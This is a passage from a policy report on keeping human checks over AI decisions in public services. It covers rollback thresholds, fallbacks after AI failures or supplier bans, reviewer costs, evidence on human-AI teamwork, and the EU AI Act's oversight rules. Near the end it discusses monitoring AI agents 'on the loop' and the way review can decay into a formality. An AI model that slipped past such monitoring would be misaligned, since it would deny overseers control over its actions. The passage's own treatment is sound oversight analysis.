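Before a service loosens its checks, it should decide what results would make it tighten them again. Otherwise the people who most want the rollout to succeed will have to interpret any bad results.

For ordinary errors, a service can return to full review when the number of errors in a sample reaches a set limit. Suppose the invented agency has improved its AI so that only 2% of its decisions are wrong, and now checks 50 decisions a week. It might return to full review whenever a weekly sample contains three or more errors. If the error rate stayed at 2%, this would happen by chance about once every 13 weeks. If the rate doubled to 4%, the chance would be 32% each week, so the agency would take about three weeks on average to return to full review, even if reviewers caught every error in the sample. At about 2,300 claims a week, that delay would mean roughly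 140 extra wrong decisions.

A lower threshold would shorten the wait but cause more false alarms, each of which triggers a period of full review. A larger sample shortens the wait and reduces false alarms. The agency can also limit the damage by capping the number of cases the AI handles while there is still little evidence, as HMRC did when it restarted its Child Benefit checks.

A single case of serious harm should be enough to pause that type of decision while someone finds the cause. If a sample reveals a faulty rule, the agency also needs to find and correct every case the rule has affected since it was last known to work, without waiting for appeals. Michigan switched off MiDAS in August 2015 but did not finish reviewing the system's unappealed fraud findings for another two years.

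Under Utah's contract with Doctronic, either the state or the company can end the pilot at any time and for any reason, but this clause doesn't require anyone to stop. The time limits are firmer. Doctronic's agreement lasts 12 months, with one possible extension of up to another 12, and Nolla's pilot ends in October 2027. An end date is a useful backstop because it prevents a pilot from becoming permanent without being evaluated.

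### Starting again after an update

A clean record applies only to the version of the AI that produced it. Amsterdam's developers changed the weights to remove one bias, then found a different one in the live test. After HMRC changed the data behind its Child Benefit checks, its pilot results were no longer a good guide.

Doctronic's contract provides for regular updates and for patients' outcomes to feed into the AI's training, but it has no rule for returning to an earlier phase after these changes. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where doctors found it too cautious. That may well be an improvement, but it also makes wrong approvals more likely. If Doctronic made such a change after 200 patients, only the last 50 of the first phase would test the version that goes on to work alone. Even if doctors found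 no errors in those 50 cases, the result would only support an upper limit of 6% on the error rate.

Repeating every stage after each small update would be wasteful and might discourage a company from fixing known faults. It takes less work to run the new version on cases that staff have already checked. If the old and new versions give different answers in 200 of 5,000 past cases, staff can read those 200 and see whether the new answers are better. Staff should then fully review a fixed number of live cases, because past cases cannot show how the new version handles situations that have not come up before.

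That number should depend on what has changed. Correcting a spelling mistake in a letter needs no new review. A new threshold, data source or group of claimants justifies reviewing at least a few hundred cases, concentrated among those the change affects. If the supplier replaces the underlying model, the service should go back to checking every case and restart the count.

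## What keeps a service running when its AI fails or is withdrawn?

When a service switches off its AI after a bad result, claims and calls keep arriving, so a fallback has to take over. Sometimes it has to do so with no notice, because software also crashes and suppliers can withdraw it.

### Stopping safely or carrying on slowly

A service can fail safe, which means it stops making new decisions and stays in the last state known to be good. Or it can carry on at reduced capacity, usually with staff doing the work by hand.

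Failing safe works well for benefits people already receive. If an AI that reviews existing claims breaks down, families can keep getting last month's amount, as long as the payment system can run without the AI. New claims are harder because there is no earlier payment to continue, so staff have to decide them by hand or make a provisional payment.

Emergency dispatch can't stop at all. A slow, rough way of sending ambulances is better than none, provided staff deal with the most urgent calls first.

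An agency should take a chatbot offline if it gives wrong advice about benefits, because people may act on its answers. They can use the ordinary web pages and phone line in the meantime, if the agency has kept both running.

### London's ambulances in 1992

In 1992 the London Ambulance Service was introducing conventional software, not AI, that tracked ambulances and chose which one to send. According to the official inquiry, South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993), staff had used it half-manually for months. They typed calls into the computer but also printed them out, and an allocator for each of three divisions could overrule the computer's choice.

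At 7am on 26 October, managers simultaneously removed the paper, rearranged the control room, merged the three divisions and had staff use only the ambulances that the computer proposed.

The software needed near-perfect information about where each ambulance was and whether it was free. It didn't get this, partly because there were radio black spots and some crews pressed the wrong status button or none. Staff could correct the errors while the morning was quiet, but fell behind as calls increased. The computer sent several ambulances to one incident or passed over the nearest ambulance, and a growing queue of error messages slowed it down. People still waiting phoned again, which added to the load. At the worst point, callers waited an average of about 10 minutes for an answer.

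The service carried fewer patients on each of the two worst days than its daily average for October, though managers blamed heavy demand. The computer had not crashed, and the inquiry concluded that it "did what it had been designed to do". A standby server would not have helped, because it would have run the same software with the same wrong locations.

On the afternoon of 27 October, the control room went back to the half-manual method that staff had used until the day before. Managers added call takers to each shift, and the method worked reasonably well for a week. Going back would probably have been much harder if the computer had worked for a year before failing.

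Shortly after 2am on 4 November, the system crashed because of code a programmer had left in three weeks earlier, which used up a little memory each time an ambulance went out. The standby server should have taken over but didn't. It was designed for a paperless control room, and nobody had tested it with the printers the service had added as a stopgap. Staff listened to the call recordings to make sure they hadn't lost any calls, then worked entirely on paper. The disruption was small because few people were calling at that hour.

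The inquiry still wanted the service to introduce a computer system, but in steps and with fully tested backups. At first, the software would only suggest ambulances to human allocators. The inquiry also noted that no coroner's court had found that a late ambulance caused a death.

### A practised backup on the busiest night

By 2017 the London Ambulance Service had a paper backup that staff regularly trained to use. Its dispatch software failed at 12.30am on New Year's Day that year, and the service's *Report on the New Year's Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017) traces the fault to an upgrade 18 months earlier that stopped a database from clearing its deleted records.

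Staff switched to paper, but it was too slow. The service usually gets 700 to 800 calls between midnight and 6am, and on New Year's Day it regularly gets more than 2,500. The service's plan was then to ask neighbouring ambulance services for help, but they were busy with their own New Year calls and could do little. Other agencies answered 494 calls. One patient who died may have had treatment delayed, though the reviews did not establish whether any delay affected the outcome.

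That April, planned maintenance went wrong and staff worked on paper overnight and until 1.30pm, with no measurable delays. The paper system could handle an ordinary morning but not the busiest night of the year. A benefits agency should likewise have a fallback that can handle its worst week, such as the week after a rule change.

The two crashes also show a limit to testing after an update. One fault took three weeks to bring the system down and the other took 18 months, so reviewing the first few hundred cases would probably not have revealed either.

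### Knowing when to switch, and being ready to

A service needs a rule for when to switch to its fallback, and waiting for the computer to crash is a poor one. In October 1992, the London Ambulance Service's dispatch computer kept running while the service collapsed, so that rule would never have triggered the switch. It is better to monitor effects on the public, such as how long callers wait or how often they call back. A benefits agency could also switch to its fallback if its AI's refusal rate suddenly doubled.

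Someone on duty must have the authority to switch to the backup before anyone knows the cause of a problem. A false alarm wastes some staff time, but waiting for a diagnosis can let thousands of wrong decisions through.

Staff also need current records they can read without the AI. Every night, the invented agency could export a list of all open claims, with each one's last decision, amount in payment and next deadline. It also has to plan how staff will enter their manual work into the computer once it is running again. In 2017 the ambulance service restarted its software within 90 minutes but took another four hours to return to normal, partly because staff had to enter the paper records. The review recommended using each paper form's number in the call log so that staff would not link the wrong records.

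Rehearsals can reveal such problems only if they are realistic. A rehearsal on a quiet night can show that staff know where to find the forms, but not whether they can keep up when the service is busy. An agency could have a team work without the AI for a full day in a busy week, using the exported list, and count how many claims they finish.

### When a government bans the supplier

An agency can also lose an AI that works well. Many public bodies rent their models from a few companies, which may have outages, raise their prices or retire the version an agency tested. A government can order its agencies to stop using a supplier.

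On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to drop products from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, after a dispute over how the military could use Claude. Agencies had six months, according to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*, but many moved much faster. Reuters' *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic* (2026) reported that the departments of State, Treasury and Health and Human Services told staff to stop using Claude by 2 March.

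The State Department had built its internal chatbot, StateChat, to work with several models. Thousands of staff use it to summarise, draft and translate documents. Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026) reports that the department replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and gave staff until 6 March to move their custom setups. The chatbot kept running, but its training data now ended in May 2024 instead of June 2025. Older data may be a nuisance for someone drafting a memo, but it could lead a chatbot that advises the public to give out-of-date rules.

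FedScoop reports that around 100 Treasury engineers who used Claude for coding switched away from it easily, but that it wasn't clear whether two NASA chatbots had another model to switch to. The health department disabled access to Claude before telling its divisions to work out which systems depended on it.

It would have been better to make that list in advance, though this is hard to do. The Treasury's public list of AI uses didn't mention Claude. The Department of Veterans Affairs used Claude inside another company's security product, which accessed the model through Amazon's cloud. An agency therefore needs to ask its suppliers which model each product runs on.

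A judge temporarily blocked the ban and in August ruled it unlawful, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). In September, Croxton (2026) reported in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the company had lost a separate challenge to the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. By late October the government had signed a new discount deal with Anthropic. An agency that has to drop a model should therefore keep its settings and test results, in case it can use the model again.

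A public service can lose access to an AI model without notice. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models. The company responded by cutting off all customers from both models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Its older models kept working. Access returned after about two and a half weeks, but only selected US organisations regained the more powerful model, as Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports. A public body in another country could not have counted on getting that model back.

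A standby model solves only part of the problem, because switching to it starts a new period of early deployment. The invented agency could run the standby silently on a few hundred claims a month to learn roughly how often it is wrong before having to rely on it.

### Prices and lock-in

Price changes are slower than bans but can also force an agency to switch products. US agencies got used to AI at promotional prices of around $1. In September 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA) announced a deal with OpenAI that charges by use, with a 50% discount for 27 months. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) reports that Anthropic's new deal also charges by use, with a 40% discount, and notes that such bills are hard to predict. By the time prices change, an agency may have built its work around the product. The procurement law scholar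 Jessica Tillipman, quoted by FedScoop, argues that leaving involves "unwinding months of institutional dependency".

The UK has a similar problem with digital suppliers in general. In June 2026 Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that the public sector depends on a few large companies, such as Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and the government seems "worryingly comfortable" with this. The committee wants ministers to use a 2027 break clause to end Palantir's contract for an NHS data platform, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Vendor lock-in on public sector data is an "unacceptable point of weakness"*. It also asked for a fully costed exit plan by the end of 2026 and for suppliers to compete again for contracts, as Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip* reports.

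The exit plan is the most useful of these for keeping a service running. Civil Service World's *The government's overreliance on firms like Palantir is undermining its vision* argues that Palantir is replaceable because other firms sell similar software. That may be true over a couple of years, but a hospital can't wait that long for its data. The State Department could change StateChat's model within days partly because the Palantir platform it runs on stayed the same. Losing the platform would probably have been much more disruptive.

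### How the human fallback fades

Staff working by hand don't depend on an AI supplier, but this fallback weakens if the agency stops using it, partly because agencies cut the jobs, as Michigan did with its fraud investigators.

The people who remain may also lose practice. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, who used AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 procedures they did without the AI. The drop of six percentage points has a margin of error of about 4.5 points.

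The result is worrying, but *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the study was not randomised and covered short periods in one country. Differences in patients or season between the two periods may have affected the result. Once doctors had the AI, they also used it for only some patients, so the group examined without it may have included fewer people with adenomas.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the doctors used AI. The researchers counted procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

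| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The groups saw different patients, so their rates should not be compared. The less experienced doctors appeared to keep some of their gain after the AI was withdrawn, but that gain almost disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor did each procedure. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. All three had started with rates below the group's average, so their near-absence raised the overall rate. The trial provides little information about those three individually.

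The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a loss of skill. Its results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, which is close to the Polish drop. The AI also didn't help them find more polyps, so they may have had little reason to rely on it. Together, the studies suggest that any decline over a few months is probably smaller than the Polish figures imply. Neither shows what happens after several years, or to people who never learned to work without AI.

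Benefits officers who rely on an AI would probably lose some of the skills they need to decide claims without it. They might still be able to read a payslip but not know a rule that changed after they last decided a claim by hand. An agency can limit this by having each officer decide some claims every month without seeing the AI's answer.

### A two-week outage

Suppose the invented agency now checks only a sample, and keeps enough staff to decide 20% of its 10,000 monthly claims by hand. If its AI fails for two weeks, about 4,600 claims arrive and staff decide about 900, leaving a backlog of around 3,700.

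When the AI comes back, it handles the new claims while staff work through the backlog. If the outage lasts $T$ weeks and staff can handle a share $s$ of normal claims, the time to clear the backlog is

$$\frac{T(1-s)}{s}$$

With $T = 2$ and $s = 0.2$, that is eight weeks.

| Share of claims that staff can handle | Backlog after two weeks | Weeks to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,200 | 18 |
| 20% | 3,700 | 8 |
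| 40% | 2,800 | 3 |
| 50% | 2,300 | 2 |

If staff take claims in order, people who applied during the outage wait four weeks on average, and the last of them waits eight. Someone who applies the day after the AI returns could get an answer sooner than anyone in the backlog. If staff are out of practice and decide a quarter fewer claims a week, clearing the backlog takes more than 11 weeks.

If the staff who normally check the AI are also the ones who clear the backlog, a system that has just failed would run unchecked for eight weeks. Those staff might not be able to review all of its new decisions instead. If checking a decision takes a quarter as long as making one, they could check only 8,000 of the 10,000 arriving each month, and the backlog would never shrink.

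Once the agency has fixed the fault, it could let the AI decide the backlog and have staff check each of those decisions. At the same speed this would take two weeks, but new claims would go unchecked in the meantime.

A safe default reduces the problem from the start. If half of the claims are renewals, the agency can keep paying those people and have staff decide only the new claims. The backlog of new claims would then be about 1,400, which staff could clear by hand in three weeks while the AI caught up on the renewals. But if the supplier has withdrawn the AI for good and there is no replacement, the total backlog will grow by 8,000 claims a month until the agency hires more people.

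## What do these safeguards cost in money and time, and when are they not worth it?

An agency that keeps enough staff to take over from a failed AI pays for them even when nothing goes wrong. Human review also costs money every month, and it makes claimants wait. The invented agency's figures give a rough idea of the benefits.

### The price of removing an error

Suppose a reviewer takes 15 minutes to check a claim and costs the agency £30 an hour. Reviewing all 10,000 claims takes 2,500 hours a month and costs £75,000. The reviewers correct 300 of the AI's 500 errors but wrongly change 95 correct decisions, so the agency makes 205 fewer wrong decisions, at a cost of about £366 each.

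Whether review is worth £366 depends on how much harm an error does. That sum is about 13 weeks of Child Benefit for one child. Review is good value if a typical error would cost a family a year of payments. It looks expensive if the family would get the error fixed within a month, although this comparison leaves out stress, debts and hours on the phone.

The agency still saves a lot compared with having no AI. If checking a claim takes a quarter as long as deciding one, deciding every claim by hand would take staff 10,000 hours a month and cost £300,000.

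### Reviewing only the riskiest claims

Deferral can make review much cheaper. Suppose the AI ranks claims by how likely it is to be wrong, and the riskiest 20% contain 70% of its errors. If staff review only those 2,000 claims, they correct 210 errors and wrongly change 16 or 17 correct decisions.

| Claims that staff review | Monthly cost | Net errors removed | Cost per error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
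| All 10,000 | £75,000 | 205 | £366 |
| The riskiest 2,000 | £15,000 | 194 | £78 |
| The other 8,000 | £60,000 | 11 or 12 | about £5,200 |
| 2,000, if the ranking is useless | £15,000 | 41 | £366 |

With a good ranking, the agency gets nearly all of the benefit for a fifth of the price. If the AI's ranking doesn't identify the risky claims, the 2,000 it picks are no better than a random sample, and nearly 460 wrong decisions remain each month instead of just over 300.

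In early deployment the agency doesn't know whether the AI's ranking of claims works. When a record is wrong, the AI may give a wrong decision a high confidence score, so its worst errors may be among the claims it ranks as safe. The agency could test the ranking by also reviewing 400 random claims from the "safe" group, for £3,000. Reviewers should find four or five errors if the ranking works as assumed, and about 12 if it is useless. If the agency treats eight or more errors as a warning, it has about a 9% chance of a false alarm when the ranking works, and about the same chance of missing the problem when the ranking is useless.

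Deferral also weakens the fallback, because the reviewers are often the people who must decide claims by hand when the AI fails. In an emergency, the staff needed for full review could decide 2,500 claims a month, but the staff needed for deferral could decide only 500. After a two-week outage, the full-review staff would clear the backlog in six weeks, and the deferral staff would take 38.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

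With an AI error rate of $e$, a catch rate of $c$ and a false override rate of $f$, review reduces the number of errors only if

$$ce > f(1-e) \quad\Rightarrow\quad e > \frac{f}{c+f}$$

For the invented agency, with $c = 0.6$ and $f = 0.01$, the break-even error rate is about 1.6%, but review becomes poor value well before the AI's error rate falls that low.

| AI's error rate | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Net errors removed | Cost per error removed |
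|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 90 | 510 | £147 |
| 5% | 300 | 95 | 205 | £366 |
| 3% | 180 | 97 | 83 | £904 |
| 2% | 120 | 98 | 22 | £3,409 |
| 1% | 60 | 99 | −39 | – |

The false override rate matters a great deal because correct decisions are much more common than wrong ones. A suspicious reviewer who catches 90% of errors but wrongly overturns 10% of correct decisions breaks even when 10% of the original decisions are wrong. At the invented agency, this reviewer would double the number of wrong decisions, from 500 to 1,000.

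In a test reported in *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI that rates teaching videos. They disagreed with 44% of the errors the researchers had planted and with 10% of the AI's correct outputs. If they had overridden the AI whenever they disagreed, checking would have helped only if the AI was wrong more than about 18% of the time. But the experts rarely revised their own ratings, so these figures probably overstate how many decisions they would have changed.

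Reviewers can avoid making things worse if they become more cautious about overruling the AI as its errors become rarer. With a $d'$ of 2.6 and an AI that is wrong 1% of the time, they would correct about 32 errors and wrongly overturn about 11 correct decisions, but each error removed would cost about £3,500.

AI checkers cost less than human reviewers, but they also make mistakes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgements by AI models checking compliance work. Detailed records of how the work was done led some models to confidently reject correct work, though they didn't make the models miss more errors. An agency therefore needs to measure how often its AI checkers, as well as its staff, wrongly override correct work.

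### When one kind of mistake does more harm

The break-even so far treats all mistakes as equally bad. If leaving an AI error in place does $w$ times as much harm as spoiling a correct decision, review is worthwhile when

$$wce > f(1-e)$$

With $w = 10$, the invented agency's break-even falls from 1.6% to about 0.17%. This is why it can make sense for a doctor to check every prescription for a dangerous drug, even if the AI is very accurate.

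Weighting errors by the harm they do can also count against review. Suppose all of the AI's errors are wrongful grants, all of the reviewers' false overrides are wrongful refusals, and a wrongful refusal does five times as much harm as a wrongful grant. The 95 wrongful refusals then do as much harm as 475 wrongful grants, more than the 300 that the reviewers correct. The agency could reduce this harm by letting a single reviewer overturn a refusal but requiring a second person's agreement to overturn a grant.

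### What a second check costs

Adding a second reviewer for every claim would cost another £75,000 a month. If either reviewer alone can overturn the AI and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second corrects 60 more errors but wrongly overturns about 94 more correct decisions, leaving the agency with about 34 more errors than with one reviewer. Even if the misses were independent, the second reviewer would reduce errors by only 26, at nearly £2,900 each.

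Having the second person check only the 395 decisions that the first reviewer changed would be much cheaper, taking about 99 hours and costing just under £3,000. With the same catch and false override rates, the second person would restore 57 of the 95 spoiled decisions and wrongly reverse three good corrections. Each error removed would cost about £55. But the second person would miss all 200 errors that the first reviewer let through.

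### Do people make an AI's decisions more accurate?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people and the AI did separately and together. In over 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

The results use Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The combination did 0.46 better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

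One group of researchers found both patterns using the same experimental design and equally accurate AI:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This weakens the case for relying on a reviewer to correct a system that already outperforms them. Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

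However, the loss of 0.23 is measured against the better of the two, and an agency launching a new system does not yet know which that is. The experiments also mostly tested ordinary performance, whereas early review is partly meant to protect against a fault that makes a normally good system fail badly. An agency that drops its reviewers because the AI did better in a trial loses that protection.

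The results are also old for such a fast-moving field, and they varied widely between experiments. Recchia and colleagues point out that the meta-analysis found no clear overall loss or gain in its 2022–23 studies. In October 2026, Vaccaro and Almaatouq's *AutoAnalysis* introduced an automated version that adds new studies as they appear. It still finds that people with AI do better than people alone, but worse than whichever performs better alone, the person or the AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cautions that the original meta-analysis mostly covers systems older than today's leading models. Because AI has improved so much, it probably now outperforms reviewers on more tasks, which would make losses from adding people more common.

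People can also lower accuracy by ignoring good advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) found across ten datasets that when the AI was right and disagreed with someone's first judgement, that person adopted its answer only 34% of the time. Results were better when a person and the AI decided separately and another person broke ties. But someone would then have to decide every claim without the AI, which would cost the invented agency £300,000 a month before any tie-breaks.

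### Judges who override risk scores

US courts provide some of the best field evidence, because judges often see a score for the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. Most of the tools that produce these scores use old statistical methods, not machine learning, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city. The data start in October 2016, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, but the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could use the more lenient judges' cases to estimate this.

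They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge didn't look worse just for being more lenient. On average, the judges' overrides raised the share of defendants who missed court or were rearrested by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than random choice.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They had similar experience and political affiliations to the rest, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They made better use of information that the algorithm lacked, and told the researchers that they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, and became harsher towards low-risk defendants after a different defendant was arrested for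 a serious violent crime while on release.

The sample had only 62 judges, so the top 10% is about six people. The result still suggests that an agency should measure its reviewers' overrides before deciding how much discretion to allow.

In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge saw the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment, a points formula based on nine factors, in some cases but not in others. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 of these cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* The judge's decisions matched the recommendation 75.5% of the time when the judge saw it and 69.9% of the time when the judge did not, but seeing it did not make the decisions significantly more accurate. The formula alone tended to do worse than the judge, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would not have caused problems.

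The algorithm did better than most judges in the mid-Atlantic city, but the judge did better than the formula in Dane County. These results are compatible because the two studies used different tools and judges. The Dane County result only partly fits the pattern in the meta-analysis, which would lead one to expect a gain from combining the judge and the formula. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had modest effects at most, and that judges show little sign of relying on them too much.

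### A child-protection trial that favours keeping people

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a more encouraging trial, which covered 4,681 children in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers decided which reports of maltreatment to investigate, and a machine-learning tool similar to Allegheny County's gave each child a risk score. The researchers randomly chose the households for which teams could see the score.

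Children in those households had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A combined measure of harm, based on six kinds of hospital visit, fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was only just statistically significant ($p = 0.046$).

The teams investigated about as many families as before but chose them better, and they did not simply pick children with high scores. The benefits came mostly in complicated cases. The tool summarised a family's history but didn't cover the new allegation, which the social workers knew about. Judging by their notes, the score seems to have let them spend less effort piecing together the history and more on what had changed.

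Grimon and Mills argue that teams with the tool would also outperform the tool alone, but the evidence for this is weaker. The law did not allow them to test the tool alone, so they simulated a rule of investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores. They assumed that children left out under this rule would have come to no extra harm, which favours the tool. The teams still did slightly better under realistic assumptions, but the difference could be due to chance. Under the rule, more Hispanic and low-income families would also have been investigated than the teams chose to investigate.

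The tool cost about $280,000 over two years, then $15,000 a year to maintain. Grimon and Mills estimate that it saved the public $1.25 million by preventing the maltreatment of about 20 children. The estimate is uncertain because some of the children may already have been victims, but even a quarter of those savings would cover the tool's first two years. Baron and colleagues also found that fewer maltreatment reports followed when supervisors in Northampton County could see a risk score.

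These trials tested adding a tool to human decisions, the reverse of what an agency does when it automates its claims and adds human review. They show that people and software can work well together, but this kind of teamwork takes a lot of staff time. A ten-minute discussion among five people uses 50 minutes, more than three times what the invented agency spends on each claim.

### When waiting does the harm

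A slow check can hurt people even if it always reaches the right answer. Some of the clearest figures come from the US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays disability benefits, though they cover waits for human decisions rather than for reviews of an AI's output.

Martin O'Malley, as head of the Social Security Administration, told Congress that about 30,000 people had died in 2023 while waiting for a decision on a disability claim (*Testimony by Martin O'Malley*, 2024). By October 2024, nearly 1.2 million people were waiting for a first decision, which took 227 days on average, up from 110 ten years earlier. O'Malley blamed the delays on a shortage of staff and money.

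Appeals took even longer. *Social Security Disability* (2020), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that 109,725 people who appealed between the 2008 and 2019 fiscal years died before getting a final decision. About 48,000 people filed for bankruptcy while waiting between 2014 and 2019, and the SSA eventually approved benefits for 44.6% of them, or roughly 21,000 people.

The waiting did not necessarily cause these deaths and bankruptcies. People who apply for disability benefits are often seriously ill, and GAO did not have the causes of death. About 45,000 other applicants had filed for bankruptcy before they applied, and about 90,000 filed after their final decision. But going without an income for over a year very likely did some harm.

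The SSA has since become faster. It reports in *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026) that first decisions took 40 fewer days in the 2026 fiscal year than in 2024, and that the backlog fell by 23%. These figures don't measure accuracy. In AARP's *Judge Losses Could Strain Disability System* (2026), retired disability appeals judges describe pressure to move quickly.

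Even a small shortage of reviewers can create a long queue. If the invented agency has 2,400 hours of review time a month instead of the 2,500 it needs, 400 more claims pile up every month. After a year, 4,800 claims are waiting, and a new claimant waits about two weeks for a 15-minute check. With 10,000 claimants a month each waiting two weeks so that the agency can remove 205 errors, claimants together wait nearly two years for each error removed.

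An agency can avoid much of the work of reviewing decisions before they take effect by paying the claims that the AI grants and checking them afterwards. It would then review only the refusals in advance. If the AI refuses 3,000 claims a month and each review takes 15 minutes, that requires 750 hours a month. The agency would have to accept that some people will spend money they later have to repay.

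Some human work is not worth keeping. In 2024 the SSA introduced a tool that cut the time to process an online Medicare claim from seven minutes to seven seconds. O'Malley said that it had handled nearly 426,000 claims and freed the equivalent of about 40 years of one employee's time for other tasks. For a task this routine, moving staff to disability claims probably does more good than having them check the tool's output.

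### Who pays for speed and who pays for error

If the invented agency stops reviewing claims, it saves £75,000 a month, and the saving appears in its budget immediately. It also lets through 205 more wrong decisions. If each does £1,000 of harm, the total is £205,000, but much of that falls on claimants and never appears in the agency's accounts. For example, when HMRC went ahead without enough experienced staff, eligible families lost their payments.

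Overpayments can also harm claimants, who may have to pay the money back. O'Malley told Congress that the SSA sometimes overpaid people because it had too few staff to act promptly, and that their debt grew with the delay. Until March 2024, the SSA by default withheld the entire monthly benefit of anyone who did not respond to a demand for repayment. It then lowered the default to 10%.

Claimants also suffer most of the harm from delay, while the agency would have to pay for the extra staff who could shorten the queue. An agency that considers only its own budget will therefore tend to hire too few reviewers, which leads to more errors or longer waits. The savings from automation can benefit the public if the agency uses them for other work. In Sweden, for example, AI reduced the number of scan readings by 44%, and a screening programme could use the staff time saved for other work.

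Individual officials have their own incentives. Alex Albright, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. When the recommendation was lenient, lenient decisions in borderline cases rose by 30–40%. Albright's explanation is that judges face less blame for a mistake if the algorithm recommended it. A reviewer who agrees with an AI also faces less blame, but the claimant suffers just as much if both are wrong.

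### Can agencies still afford a human in the loop?

US officials disagreed publicly in October 2026 about whether human review is worth its cost. Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* that Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, told a conference that the government no longer had the resources to keep a person in the loop. He wanted AI agents to do the work and then report back, which would put people on the loop instead. The agents would have minimal access, and the department would monitor them continuously.

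Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, favoured keeping people in the loop and compared using AI to giving a child a gun, because the adult remains responsible. Both officials work in IT, and the discussion was largely about security. Continuous monitoring may stop an AI agent from getting into the wrong database, but it would not reveal that the agent had misread someone's payslip.

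Spatola, a social psychologist, argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (May 2026) that pressure to work faster can turn human review into a formality. In Spatola's research, people relied more over time on tools built for quick answers, and then became worse at noticing even obvious errors. If Spatola is right, an agency can keep a human reviewer and still lose most of the protection.

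Suppose the invented agency in the cost model halves the time for each review to seven and a half minutes, saving £37,500 a month. If the false override rate stays the same, each error removed will cost more than before once the catch rate falls below about 40%. Below 19%, the reviewers will spoil more decisions than they correct.

Rojas is right that an agency can't rely on reviewers it doesn't have. But if it can pay for only half the hours, it could spend those 1,250 hours on the riskiest 2,000 claims and give each more than half an hour.

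## What does the law require, and who answers when the check fails?

The law may limit how far an agency can cut its reviewers' hours. The main rules in Europe and North America all give people some role in decisions that seriously affect someone. Few require evidence that those people catch mistakes, and some don't mention redundancy.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" AI, which includes systems that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits. It divides the duties between the provider, usually the company that builds the system, and the deployer, such as the benefits agency that uses it.

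Article 14 of the EU AI Act is mostly about the provider's design. Providers must build high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse an output and bring the system to a safe stop, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. The Act does not require a person to approve each decision (a human in the loop), so a person may instead monitor the system and intervene when necessary (a human on the loop).

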